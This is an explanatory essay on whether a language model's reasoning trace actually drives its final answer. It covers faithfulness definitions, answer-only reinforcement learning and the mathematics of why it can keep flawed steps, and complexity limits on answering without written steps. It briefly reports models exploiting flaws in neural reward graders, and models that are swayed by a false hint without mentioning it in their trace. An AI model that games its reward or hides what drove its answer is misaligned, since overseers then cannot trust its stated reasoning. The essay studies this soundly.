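# Do reasoning traces produce a model's answers, or only accompany them?

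## Reasoning traces and the three questions asked about them

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. On a mathematics problem, it reads much like a student's scratch work, in which the model restates the problem, tries a method, computes something, backs up, and tries again. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering, sometimes many pages. OpenAI's o1 introduced this kind of model in 2024.

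Because traces are in ordinary language, people read them as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, and estimated that 217 of them rely, for part of their method or safety case, on the trace being a true account of how the model computed its answer. But the model may have reached the answer some other way, and even a trace that did shape the answer can contain wrong steps or leave out the deciding factor.

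### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

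Suppose a model is asked to "Reduce 16/64 to lowest terms" and has so far written "Divide top and bottom by". Most of the probability for the next token might be on "16", with some on "2" and "4". If the software draws "2", that token becomes part of the input to the next run, like the question, and "8/32" becomes a likely continuation. The text is the only information carried over from one run to the next. The software does store intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that when a model writes "aha", the only change for the next run is that the text is one token longer.

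Trace and answer come out of the same loop. Special marker tokens separate them, and the blog post *what is reasoning* shows how this works in OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS models: once the model has produced the marker for the trace, a small program routes the text that follows into its own channel. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the whole process as a product of two probabilities, here slightly simplified:

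p(trace, answer | question) = p(trace | question) × p(answer | question, trace)

Each factor is a product of token probabilities, each conditioned on all the earlier tokens. The last factor matters most here. The model has both the question and the trace in its input when it answers, but the formula doesn't specify how much the answer depends on either.

### Training on answers alone

Developers start from a model that has already learned to predict human text, so it can write plausible solutions, and some of them are correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to improve on that, used to train an experimental model called R1-Zero. The software sampled 16 responses to each question, each with a trace and an answer. A simple rule compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones, and a compiler ran solutions to programming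 problems against test cases. A response earned reward for a correct answer and for placing its trace between the right markers. The training algorithm then compared each response with the other 15 and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

This adjustment applies to the whole response, so a successful response becomes more likely along with everything in its trace, including lines that contributed nothing. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about five million responses. No person or program graded the reasoning in any of them. DeepSeek's researchers chose this deliberately, because they suspected that human-defined patterns of reasoning would limit the model and had seen models learn to exploit flaws in neural networks used as graders. Other names for this kind of answer-only reward include outcome-based reward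 and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The R1 model that DeepSeek released is a less pure case. Its developers first trained it on thousands of curated examples with conversational traces. They also added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese. Late in training, they added rewards based on human preferences. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, while the harmlessness reward also covered the trace. None of these rewards depends on whether a step of mathematics is correct.

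A response might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom. The answer is correct, since dividing both numbers by 16 gives 1/4, but cancelling a shared digit is not a valid operation. The same move turns 36/64 into 3/4, when the correct value is 9/16. A checker that compares final answers gives this response the same reward as one that divides by 16.

### Used, correct, complete

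People who ask whether a trace is "real" reasoning usually have one of three things in mind.

- **Causal importance.** How much would the answer change if the trace were different or absent?
- **Validity.** Are the steps correct, and do they lead to the answer?
- **Disclosure.** Does the trace mention the things that influenced the answer?

A trace can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. In the three invented cases below, the fraction problem includes the remark "a classmate got 1/4", and the model answers 1/4.

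| The trace | How the answer came about | Used? | Valid? | Discloses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel the sixes. That leaves 1/4." | The remark tilted the model towards a method that lands on 1/4, and the model then copied the result from its trace. | Yes | No | No |
| "16 divides both numbers, so the fraction is 1/4." | The fraction is common in the training text. The model would have answered 1/4 with no trace at all. | No | Yes | No |
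| "The classmate got 1/4, so I will go with that. Cancelling the sixes agrees." | The remark settled the answer, trace or no trace. | No | No | Yes |

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone who knows fractions can check validity by reading the trace, without access to the model. To test causal importance, an experimenter has to edit or remove the trace and see whether the answer changes. To test disclosure, the experimenter deletes the classmate's remark from the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the original trace mentioned the remark.

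The literature tends to use one word, faithfulness, for all of this. Later work on traces inherited its usage from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which credits the term to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues. A faithful explanation accurately represents the process behind a model's prediction, while a plausible one convinces people. An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought this might be the worst combination, for instance when a judge relies on a program's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. They drew two practical rules from the distinction. Human opinions about the quality of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness also should not rely on the correct answers, because a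 wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation just as much as a right one. By these rules, a teacher who marks down the cancelled sixes has graded the explanation's validity and learned nothing about its faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation only approximates the process it describes, so counterexamples to any method are easy to find and we learn little from one.

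Some later definitions combine these questions. In a 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues called a trace faithful if it is procedurally correct and also reflects the model's decision process. By that definition, a model that cancels digits and writes "I cancel the digits" has given an unfaithful account, which seems wrong because the account is accurate even though the method is bad. They concede the point in the 2026 version, noting that a model "can itself reason incorrectly", but they still list soundness among four criteria that they call jointly necessary. The other three criteria fit the scheme above fairly well. Causal relevance and causal dependence belong to causal importance, and completeness belongs to disclosure.

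*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a different pair of properties, causal importance and verifiability. A trace is verifiable if it is explicit enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. Verifiability is similar to validity but not the same, because a reader can follow the cancelled sixes to 1/4 even though the cancellation is invalid. Readers can therefore learn little from a finding that traces are "unfaithful" until they know which test produced it.

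### The paths from question to answer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, draw a diagram with three points: the question (strictly, the whole prompt), the trace and the answer. Arrows run from the question to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and directly from the question to the answer. The direct arrow exists because each token in a language model can depend on all the tokens before it, so the question is still available when the model writes its answer. On a given task, though, a model may use only some of the arrows.

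Bao and colleagues call it a causal chain when the question affects the answer only through the trace. For example, a model simplifying 16/64 takes its answer from the "1/4" it has just written, so if someone changes that line to "1/8", the answer becomes 1/8. With a common cause, the question produces the trace and the answer separately. The question alone is enough for the model to answer 1/4, and it also prompts some text about fractions. The trace and answer agree because both come from the same question, so the output looks identical to that of a causal chain. Bao and colleagues describe such a model as explaining when it appears to be reasoning. In many cases, the question affects the answer both directly and through the trace.

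Only interventions can tell these apart. The experimenter holds the question fixed, swaps in a different trace, and measures

E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)

where Z is the question, X the trace and Y the answer, and "do(X)" means that the experimenter has set the trace by hand. In practice this is the change in the model's accuracy. A difference of zero suggests that the arrow from trace to answer is idle. Holding the trace fixed and altering the question tests the direct arrow in the same way.

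*CASE* (2026) describes a way to cut the direct arrow from question to answer by masking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens, so that the answer tokens cannot draw on the question tokens. But the model's internal states at each position in the trace have already absorbed information about the question, and the mask leaves those states in place. Information about the question can therefore still reach the answer through the trace without appearing in its words. Jia and Mu (2026) also caution in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that showing the trace constrains the answer leaves open whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer.

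Most users of commercial products never see the raw trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, users always see a summary written by a different model. On newer Claude models, even the summary is off by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers a summary on request, although the hidden tokens still take up room in the model's input. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement of raw thoughts and "thought summaries". In the diagram, a summary is connected only to the trace, with no arrow leading to the answer. Anthropic's documentation states that the model doing the reasoning never receives the summary. The summary therefore has no causal importance for that answer, whether or not the trace does. A summary that read "simplified the fraction to 1/4" would also hide the cancelled sixes. DeepSeek-R1 shows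 its traces in full, which makes it convenient for outside experiments.

### Computation, commentary, or a learned aid

Researchers who accept all of the above still disagree about what a typical trace is.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) treat the reasoning trace as part of the computation. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes information through a fixed stack of layers, from earlier to later. A result computed in a later layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. This argument applies only to hard problems. On easy ones, models tend to write out the steps but could stop doing so. The paper also argues that because models learned to write from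 human text, by default they use the words in a trace roughly as people would. However, the trace may leave out some of the reasoning that matters.

The opposing view is that the trace is commentary on an answer the model has in effect already settled. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls the two positions "CoT-as-computation" and "CoT-as-rationalisation". Barez and colleagues think rationalisation is common enough that a trace should never count as an explanation without further checks. One of their examples is a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, a model may write 32 in its last step and never mention the hint. They still recommend keeping traces for communication and monitoring.

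Kambhampati and colleagues take neither side. They accept that writing a trace helps the model, and deny that the words need to mean what they appear to mean. They suggest, as a speculation, viewing the trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to supply for itself. For a task T, a useful addition PA is any text for which

P(model solves T given T + PA) > P(model solves T given T alone)

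and the inequality does not require PA to be true, or even legible. "Cancel the sixes" qualifies if 1/4 follows it often enough. They grant that passages of a trace may happen to make sense as reasoning. Their objection is to anyone relying on it.

The commentary view is the only one of these that denies causal importance. Korbak's group and Kambhampati's disagree about whether training on human text keeps the words of a trace tied to their ordinary meaning or only preserves their style. Both groups expect that heavier training on answers alone could weaken any such tie. The views may also hold for different problems. Jia and Mu found that answers depended more on the trace as tasks got harder for the model. That could be because a model trained on many examples of 16/64 needs no working to produce 1/4, but may well need every line to simplify a fraction made of two forty-digit numbers.

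## What rewarding only the final answer selects for

Training that rewards only the final answer makes responses that end in correct answers more likely, "with no guarantees of trace correctness", as Kambhampati and colleagues put it. So if a model writes a certain kind of trace after training, we can infer that this kind of trace tended to come before correct answers, or at least didn't prevent them, but not that its steps are right.

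This selection argument shows only that rewarding the final answer doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. Training might still favor valid reasoning in practice, because it leads to correct answers more often. That depends on how training assigns credit across a trace and how much a flawed step reduces the number of correct answers.

### The same credit for every token

Write π(y | q) for the probability that the model, given question q, produces the response y (trace and answer together). Let R(y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The aim of training is to raise the average reward

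J = Σ π(y | q) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The symbol ∇, the gradient, stands for the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so as to increase a quantity fastest. R(y) doesn't depend on the parameters, so only π changes. Using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇J = Σ π(y | q) R(y) ∇log π(y | q)

This is an average over the model's own responses, which means that software can estimate it by sampling some. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

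∇log π(y | q) = Σ ∇log π(token t | q, all tokens before t)

Combining the last two lines gives the basic policy-gradient update, in which the single number R(y) multiplies the term for every token in the response.

DeepSeek's researchers used a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). As *DeepSeek-R1* sets out, it replaces R(y) with each response's "advantage" over its group of 16:

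A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, no response's reward differs from the mean, and the question provides no signal. The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from an earlier version of the model, but neither separates good steps from bad ones.

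In a correct response, then, every token gets the same +1.73, whether it belongs to the line that solved the problem, a wrong turn the model later abandoned, or a "Hmm". The resulting changes in probability differ, since a token that was already almost certain can't become much more likely. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) object in *RL in Name Only?* that this skips the problem reinforcement learning normally exists to solve, which is working out which of many actions earned the reward. In their analysis, the whole response counts as one action, and GRPO is close to the much simpler method of sampling responses, sorting them by whether the answer is correct, and fine-tuning the model towards the correct ones and away from the rest.

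Their experiments mostly support this. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with the simpler method. The gap was larger on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. There the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 71.4% with GRPO and 65.9% with the simpler method. It reached only 53.6% when it trained on correct responses alone, so incorrect responses are evidently useful for training too.

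All the text in one response gets equal credit, but credit can differ when averaged over many samples. "Hmm" gains credit in successful responses and loses it in failed ones. On average, a piece of text gains credit only if the model succeeds more often after writing it than after writing something else at the same point.

### Three kinds of trace

An invented example shows how rewarding only the final answer affects a mixture of traces. Suppose a model writes one of three kinds of trace for a type of problem. Valid traces have correct steps. Flawed but helpful traces contain a wrong step but still help the model reach the right answer, perhaps because the model misstates a rule and then applies the correct version. Useless traces are general remarks about the topic. The model answers correctly 90% of the time after a valid trace or a flawed but helpful one, and 30% of the time after a useless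 one.

Out of 1,000 responses, 200 have valid traces, 300 flawed ones and 500 useless ones. The correct responses number 180, 270 and 150. Now throw away every wrong response and retrain the model to write traces in the proportions found among the 600 that remain. In general,

new share = old share × success rate / average success rate

| Kind of trace | Success rate | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Limit |
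|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.9 | 20% | 30% | 36% | 40% |
| Flawed but helpful | 0.9 | 30% | 45% | 54% | 60% |
| Useless | 0.3 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| *All correct answers* | | *60%* | *75%* | *84%* | *90%* |

The useless traces fade quickly, but the ratio of valid to flawed traces stays at 2 to 3 throughout training, because both kinds lead to correct answers equally often. Accuracy climbs from 60% towards 90%, while flawed positives (responses with a correct answer but a wrong step in the trace) grow from 45% of all correct responses to 58% after two rounds. Anyone who looks only at accuracy will miss this growth and conclude that the model is learning to reason.

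If all three kinds of trace succeeded equally often, their shares would change only by luck. If valid traces succeeded 90% of the time and flawed ones only 60%, the ratio of valid to flawed would grow by half in every round, from 2:3 to 1:1 to 3:2. After two rounds, valid traces would make up just over half of the total. Even a small difference compounds. If flawed traces succeeded 89% of the time instead, the ratio would rise from 2:3 to about 2:1 after a hundred rounds.

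The example simplifies training by holding the success rates fixed, while real training also changes how well the model answers after each kind of trace. It also treats a trace as a single choice, although a model makes thousands of choices per trace.

### When training reinforces a step

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) applies the same logic to individual steps. In its simplified model of training, a trace has S steps. At each step the language model picks one operation from a fixed set, and that operation determines the next token. Training can change how often the language model picks each operation at each position, but it can't add new operations. A checker examines only the final output, and the language model trains on the traces that pass.

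For any operation at any step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success | step chosen) / P(success | step not chosen)

They then prove that the average change in the model's score for that choice is proportional to

P(chosen | success) × (1 − P(chosen)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

If ρ is above 1, the last factor is positive and training reinforces the step; if ρ is below 1, training suppresses it. By Bayes' rule, the whole product equals P(chosen | success) − P(chosen), which is how over-represented the step is among the successes. In the first round in the table, valid traces are 20% of all responses and 30% of the successful ones, so they gain ten points.

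The ratios at the start of that example are about 1.7 for valid traces, 1.9 for flawed ones and 0.33 for useless ones. Flawed traces have a higher ratio than valid ones only because their alternatives include a larger proportion of useless traces. The formula doesn't include the step's correctness, which can matter only through its effect on success.

That effect can be enough for training to recover the correct chain. Barzilai and his co-authors prove that this happens with high probability if, at every position, the correct operation keeps a ratio of at least 1 + α and every other operation keeps a ratio below 1 as the model improves. The number of updates needed grows roughly with S² and also with 1 + 1/α, so doubling the length of the chain makes training about four times as long. A model that rarely picks the right operations at the start needs many more updates.

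The paper considers the case where each wrong step still leaves some chance λ of reaching an accepted answer. Then α is at least (1 − λ)/λ, with λ taken from the most forgiving step. If a mistake ruins the answer half the time, this bound is 1 and learning is fast. If the model recovers from nine mistakes in ten, the bound is about 0.11. As λ approaches 1, the advantage disappears, as with the flawed but helpful trace. Its error doesn't lower the chance of an accepted answer, so training puts no pressure on the model to remove it.

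On other problems, correct steps help, but the benefit is almost never visible. One example is finding the product of a hidden subset of a string of d bits, each +1 or −1. The model decides bit by bit which ones to include. Any wrong selection still gives the right product half the time, so including a right bit helps only if every other decision is also right. For a model that starts by guessing, α is 1/2^(d−1), which for 20 bits is about two in a million. The authors think real reasoning problems are rarely like this, because partial progress usually improves the odds of a correct answer.

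The paper's most interesting result is about training that settles on a wrong chain. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model must write two more digits, each a 1 or a 2. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, but accepts 2, 2 only after the prompt 1. Always writing 1 therefore succeeds every time, while always writing 2 succeeds half the time.

Suppose the model starts out writing 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the next digit is also 1, which has probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds only when the next digit is also 2 and the prompt was 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The task-advantage ratio of the correct step is therefore 2p/(1 − p), which exceeds 1 exactly when p > 1/3. Barzilai and his co-authors prove that the outcome of training depends on this threshold. A model that starts above 1/3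 reaches 100% success, while one that starts below it converges to writing 2, 2, which succeeds 50% of the time, even though the perfect strategy was available throughout training. They conclude that answer-only training "does not inherently recover a ground-truth chain of thought".

A developer would notice this failure because accuracy stays at 50%. The mixture in the table is harder to catch because accuracy ends up as high as it would with valid traces alone.

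### The case that valid reasoning wins

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) contains the strongest theoretical result on the other side. In the task it analyzes, the prompt lists the links of two separate n-point chains in no particular order, then names a starting point. The model has to find the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point after another until it writes one of the two end points, and the reward depends only on whether that end point is the right one.

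Rewarding only the final answer doesn't single out the sensible method, which is to follow the links forward. The paper constructs a model that mostly steps backwards, occasionally steps forwards, and almost never leaves the correct chain. This model also finishes at the right end nearly every time, though its trace can be arbitrarily long.

Even so, they prove that policy-gradient training leads a very small Transformer (one layer, with simplified attention) to the direct method, provided the training data contains enough easy examples, which start within a few links of the end. The model then learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, and the training time grows only with n²/ε². The learned method also works for starting points much further from the end than those in the easy examples.

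The proof shows why. An untrained model sometimes jumps between the chains, and after a long jump the two ends are equally likely, so its answer is right about half the time. Every extra step is another chance to jump. A model that goes straight to the end therefore succeeds more often than one that wanders, and in Barzilai's terms the forward step has a ratio above 1. Without easy examples this advantage almost disappears, because an untrained model that starts far from the end will almost certainly jump at some point whatever its next step is, and it succeeds about half the time either way. The paper proves that in this case the model's behaviour barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

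Ran-Milo and colleagues also tried this on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of arithmetic equations that define variables in terms of one another. They rewarded the model for the final answer and the output format. Training only on problems at the hardest level gave 52.9% accuracy at that level, while training on a mixture from easiest to hardest gave 96.2%. A mixture that stopped at level 10 of 15 still gave 91.6% on the hardest problems, which were not in its training data. On a version with a single chain of dependencies, the team had a language model label 100 correct solutions, and 98 were labeled as tracing the chain back from the target variable and then computing the values forward in order.

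This is good evidence that answer-only training can produce orderly, valid traces, but it comes from problems where a model that computes variables in the wrong order or skips one will probably get the wrong number. The theorem also assumes a model that already leans slightly towards forward steps, so training amplifies an existing tendency, as in the two-digit example.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make a more general claim. Let α now be the probability of a correct answer after a correct trace, β the probability of a correct answer after an incorrect trace, and c the current share of correct traces. With a large enough group of responses, the average GRPO advantage is

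correct traces: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ
incorrect traces: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, correct traces have a positive average advantage and incorrect ones a negative average, so the share of correct traces rises. The condition is mild, and it seems likely to hold on most problems.

The problem is that the theorem treats all incorrect traces as one group, though some earn much more reward than others. In the three-trace example, α is 0.9 and β is 0.525, the average over flawed and useless traces. The condition holds comfortably, and the share of valid traces rises, as the theorem predicts. But the average advantage of −0.15 for incorrect traces combines −0.61 for the useless ones with +0.61 for the flawed ones, the same as for valid traces. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would widen the gap between α and β. Here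 β rises because the incorrect traces that remain are the flawed ones, which usually reach the right answer. The gap closes, and the share of valid traces stops rising at 40%. The theorem predicts that this share will rise, but not how far. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the condition can fail when a bias from earlier training happens to produce right answers, in which case "improper model biases could be unintentionally reinforced".

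Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Earlier research had found that, given many attempts at each problem, the base model eventually solves as many problems as the trained one, which suggested that answer-only training adds little. Wen and colleagues suspected that the base model was often reaching correct answers through bad reasoning, so they counted an attempt only if its trace was also correct. A smaller reasoning model checked each trace several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The difference was less clear on easier problem sets, and training brought no improvement on one with many physics questions.

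They also repeated the training run and tracked it over time. The share of correct answers that came with correct traces rose from the first steps, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the checker still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of those responses. This roughly matches the pattern in the table, though the traces might have kept improving with more training, or the checker might have made errors. Kambhampati's group found a starker case in the maze experiments described in a later section, where accuracy rose while the traces stayed almost entirely invalid. Yu and colleagues' measurements in language models also come later.

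My reading of these papers would be wrong if it pitted them against each other, because they agree on the mechanism.

Training reinforces whatever raises the success rate, so it reinforces valid steps to the extent that errors lead to wrong answers. Errors matter a lot in a long calculation with one possible result, but little when the answer is easy to guess or later steps can correct them.

### Longer traces and mixed languages

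If training selects for success alone, other properties of a trace should drift, and two of them visibly did in R1-Zero.

During training, the traces of DeepSeek's model grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek's researchers took this as the model learning to spend more time on reflection and verification. Wen and colleagues offer an explanation that follows the same logic as their theorem about correct and incorrect reasoning: if long traces succeed more often than short ones, training will favour them. On simple problems, writing long traces would just be overthinking.

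Samineni and colleagues think much of the growth in length is a side effect of how GRPO is calculated. The version they analyse divides each response's advantage by its length. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 1,000 tokens long. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, wrong responses first got shorter and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. Training on correct responses alone produced no such growth. These results fit their account well, at least for a small model on a puzzle. The account may not apply to R1-Zero, since the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* scores each response as a whole and doesn't divide by length. Either way, a longer trace isn't in itself a sign of better reasoning.

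R1-Zero's traces also mixed English and Chinese, which lowered the reward only if it led to wrong answers. For R1, DeepSeek's researchers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, and they tested its effect on a smaller model. Without this reward, the language of the traces became steadily less consistent during training. The reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same, and slightly lowered coding scores.

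Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced language mixing to answer-only training by comparing models from successive stages. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on human-written responses and human preferences, switched languages on 8.8% of mathematics problems posed in Chinese. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, did so on 77.4%. In a separate training run, mixing increased step by step, and within each group of responses the mixed ones scored higher, so GRPO reinforced them. R1-Zero did not fit this pattern. In their tests it mixed languages less than R1 did, perhaps because they always selected the most probable token.

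Mixing languages may even improve accuracy. When Li and colleagues blocked English tokens so that QwQ-32B-Preview could reason only in Chinese, its accuracy on one set of problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, though it rose on problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Many of the switches were ordinary, such as an English technical term in a Chinese sentence, and a bilingual reader would follow them easily. Language mixing is therefore evidence that answer-only training doesn't select for readability, but it provides little evidence about whether the steps are valid.

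### Selected for correct answers, and a cause of them

A trace that training kept because its answer was correct may still have influenced that answer, and the mathematics above suggests that it did.

The 16 responses to a single question form something like a randomised experiment. The model and the question are the same each time, and the traces differ only because the software draws tokens at random. Only the text passes from one token to the next, so a given trace is equally likely to lead to a correct answer whether the model wrote it or an experimenter pasted it in. If the answer didn't depend on the trace, every trace would succeed equally often on that question, and the average update would favour none of them. When one kind of trace reliably leads to more correct answers than another on the same question, something in those traces must be affecting the answer.

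The feature of a trace that helps produce correct answers may not be the one a reader would pick out. For example, traces full of "wait" may do better only because they contain more recalculation. Rewarding correct answers could still make the word more common, because a parameter change that makes the model recalculate more may also make it write "wait" more.

The answer can also stop depending on the trace as training continues. Each update reinforces the answer tokens as well as the trace, so the model may become likely to answer a familiar question correctly after any trace. The trace then no longer affects the answer to that question, but the reward is the same as before. Since nothing in that reward discourages writing the trace, the model may keep producing it.

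## Which problems cannot be solved without written steps

Training may teach a model to answer familiar questions correctly whatever its trace contains, but it can't do this for every problem. A model performs a fixed number of operations in sequence before it picks each token, and some problems need more than that. If a model reliably solves such a problem, it must have carried intermediate results forward in its trace. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that traces help produce a model's answers.

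### Following a ball under five cups

Korbak and colleagues pointed out that a later layer's result can return to an earlier layer only as a written token. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 layers' worth of dependent operations before it has to write a token. A longer question lets the model compute at more positions in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 2. A model with a trace can write down the ball's position after each swap: 3, 2, 2, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one swap, so a thousand swaps need more tokens than four do, but no more layers.

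A model that must answer at once has to process all the swaps in one pass through its layers. One layer could merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, recording how each pair rearranges all five cups, and the next could merge the pairs into fours. A thousand swaps would then take ten rounds of merging instead of a thousand separate steps. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed, so with enough swaps the model runs out of layers.

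Some versions of the game have a shortcut that avoids this. With two cups, the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a model can count them all at once. More elaborate shortcuts exist for three and four cups. Nobody knows of one for five or more, and a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that none exists.

The conjecture is that a class of problems called NC¹ contains some that lie outside another class, TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, provided that its gates can count and its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. NC¹ uses simpler gates but lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the merging method does. Tracking a ball under five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a fixed-depth shortcut for it would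 give one for every other problem in the class.

### What written steps add

Earlier work had shown that a Transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this result to prove limits on two kinds of school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the numbers within a fixed vocabulary, they worked with remainders after division by a prime. They assumed the conjecture above and that the model stores its internal numbers with limited precision, as real models do.

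Under these assumptions, for any fixed number of layers, there is some problem size at which no setting of the parameters gives the right answer every time, even if the model's width grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The total amount of computation is modest, so Feng and colleagues attribute this to how little of the work can run in parallel.

With written steps, a very small model is enough. Five layers with five attention heads each (the units that look things up at earlier positions) can evaluate expressions of any length, and four layers can solve the equations. The width stays the same as the problems get longer, though some parameter values may have to grow. The model rewrites the whole expression each time with one operation carried out. Using remainders after division by 7, a trace might run

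3 × (5 + 4) − 2 → 3 × 2 − 2 → 6 − 2 → 4

Each line the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so the "effective depth" of the computation grows with the length of the trace.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained Transformers on these two tasks and on two standard programming exercises, including finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and could also handle longer inputs than they had trained on. But a model can also learn far more per example from a worked solution than from a bare answer, so the experiments don't isolate how much of the gap comes from the limit on depth.

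*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) answers the question of how many steps a model needs by varying how fast the number of tokens written before the answer grows with the input length n.

| Tokens written | Rough number for n = 1,000 | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰, which leaves out the five cups |
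| Logarithmic | 10 | Little or nothing more. It still can't always tell whether a network of one-way links has a route between two points |
| Linear | 1,000 | The five cups, and any other process that moves between a fixed number of states |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | The one-way route problem as well |
| Any fixed power of n | | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P |

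The proof of what steps add has the model imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one machine step per token. The hard part is memory. To find out what it last wrote in some cell of the machine's tape, the model has to find an earlier position with a matching number. Attention produces averages, so a count x at position i comes out as x/i, and equal counts at different positions look different. Merrill and Sabharwal fix this with a function that rescales a list of numbers to length 1:

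φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / length of (x, y, −x, −y)

The factor 1/i cancels, so φ(x/i, 1/i) equals φ(x, 1) at every position i. Two such lists have an inner product of 1 exactly when the original counts are equal, so attention can use the inner product to find the match.

This construction assumes an idealised Transformer in which attention splits its weight equally among the best matches, no position can attend to itself, and the normalisation step is slightly more general than the usual one. The limits in the table hold without these assumptions, although some of the limits depend on conjectures about complexity classes. A later overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), confirms that essentially all known results still place Transformers without a trace inside TC⁰.

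Both papers are about what a model can do with some setting of its parameters, which doesn't establish that training will find that setting. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* showed how much finding it can depend on having easy examples.

### Where the limit falls for a real model

The theorems prove that a given model needs its trace beyond some problem size, but they don't specify that size, which could be enormous. If every layer of a 100-layer model merged pairs of swaps perfectly, the model could follow 2¹⁰⁰ swaps, or about 10³⁰, without writing anything. No real model comes close, but that is because of its width and what it has learned. We therefore can't use the theory to determine whether a particular model needs its trace for 50 swaps.

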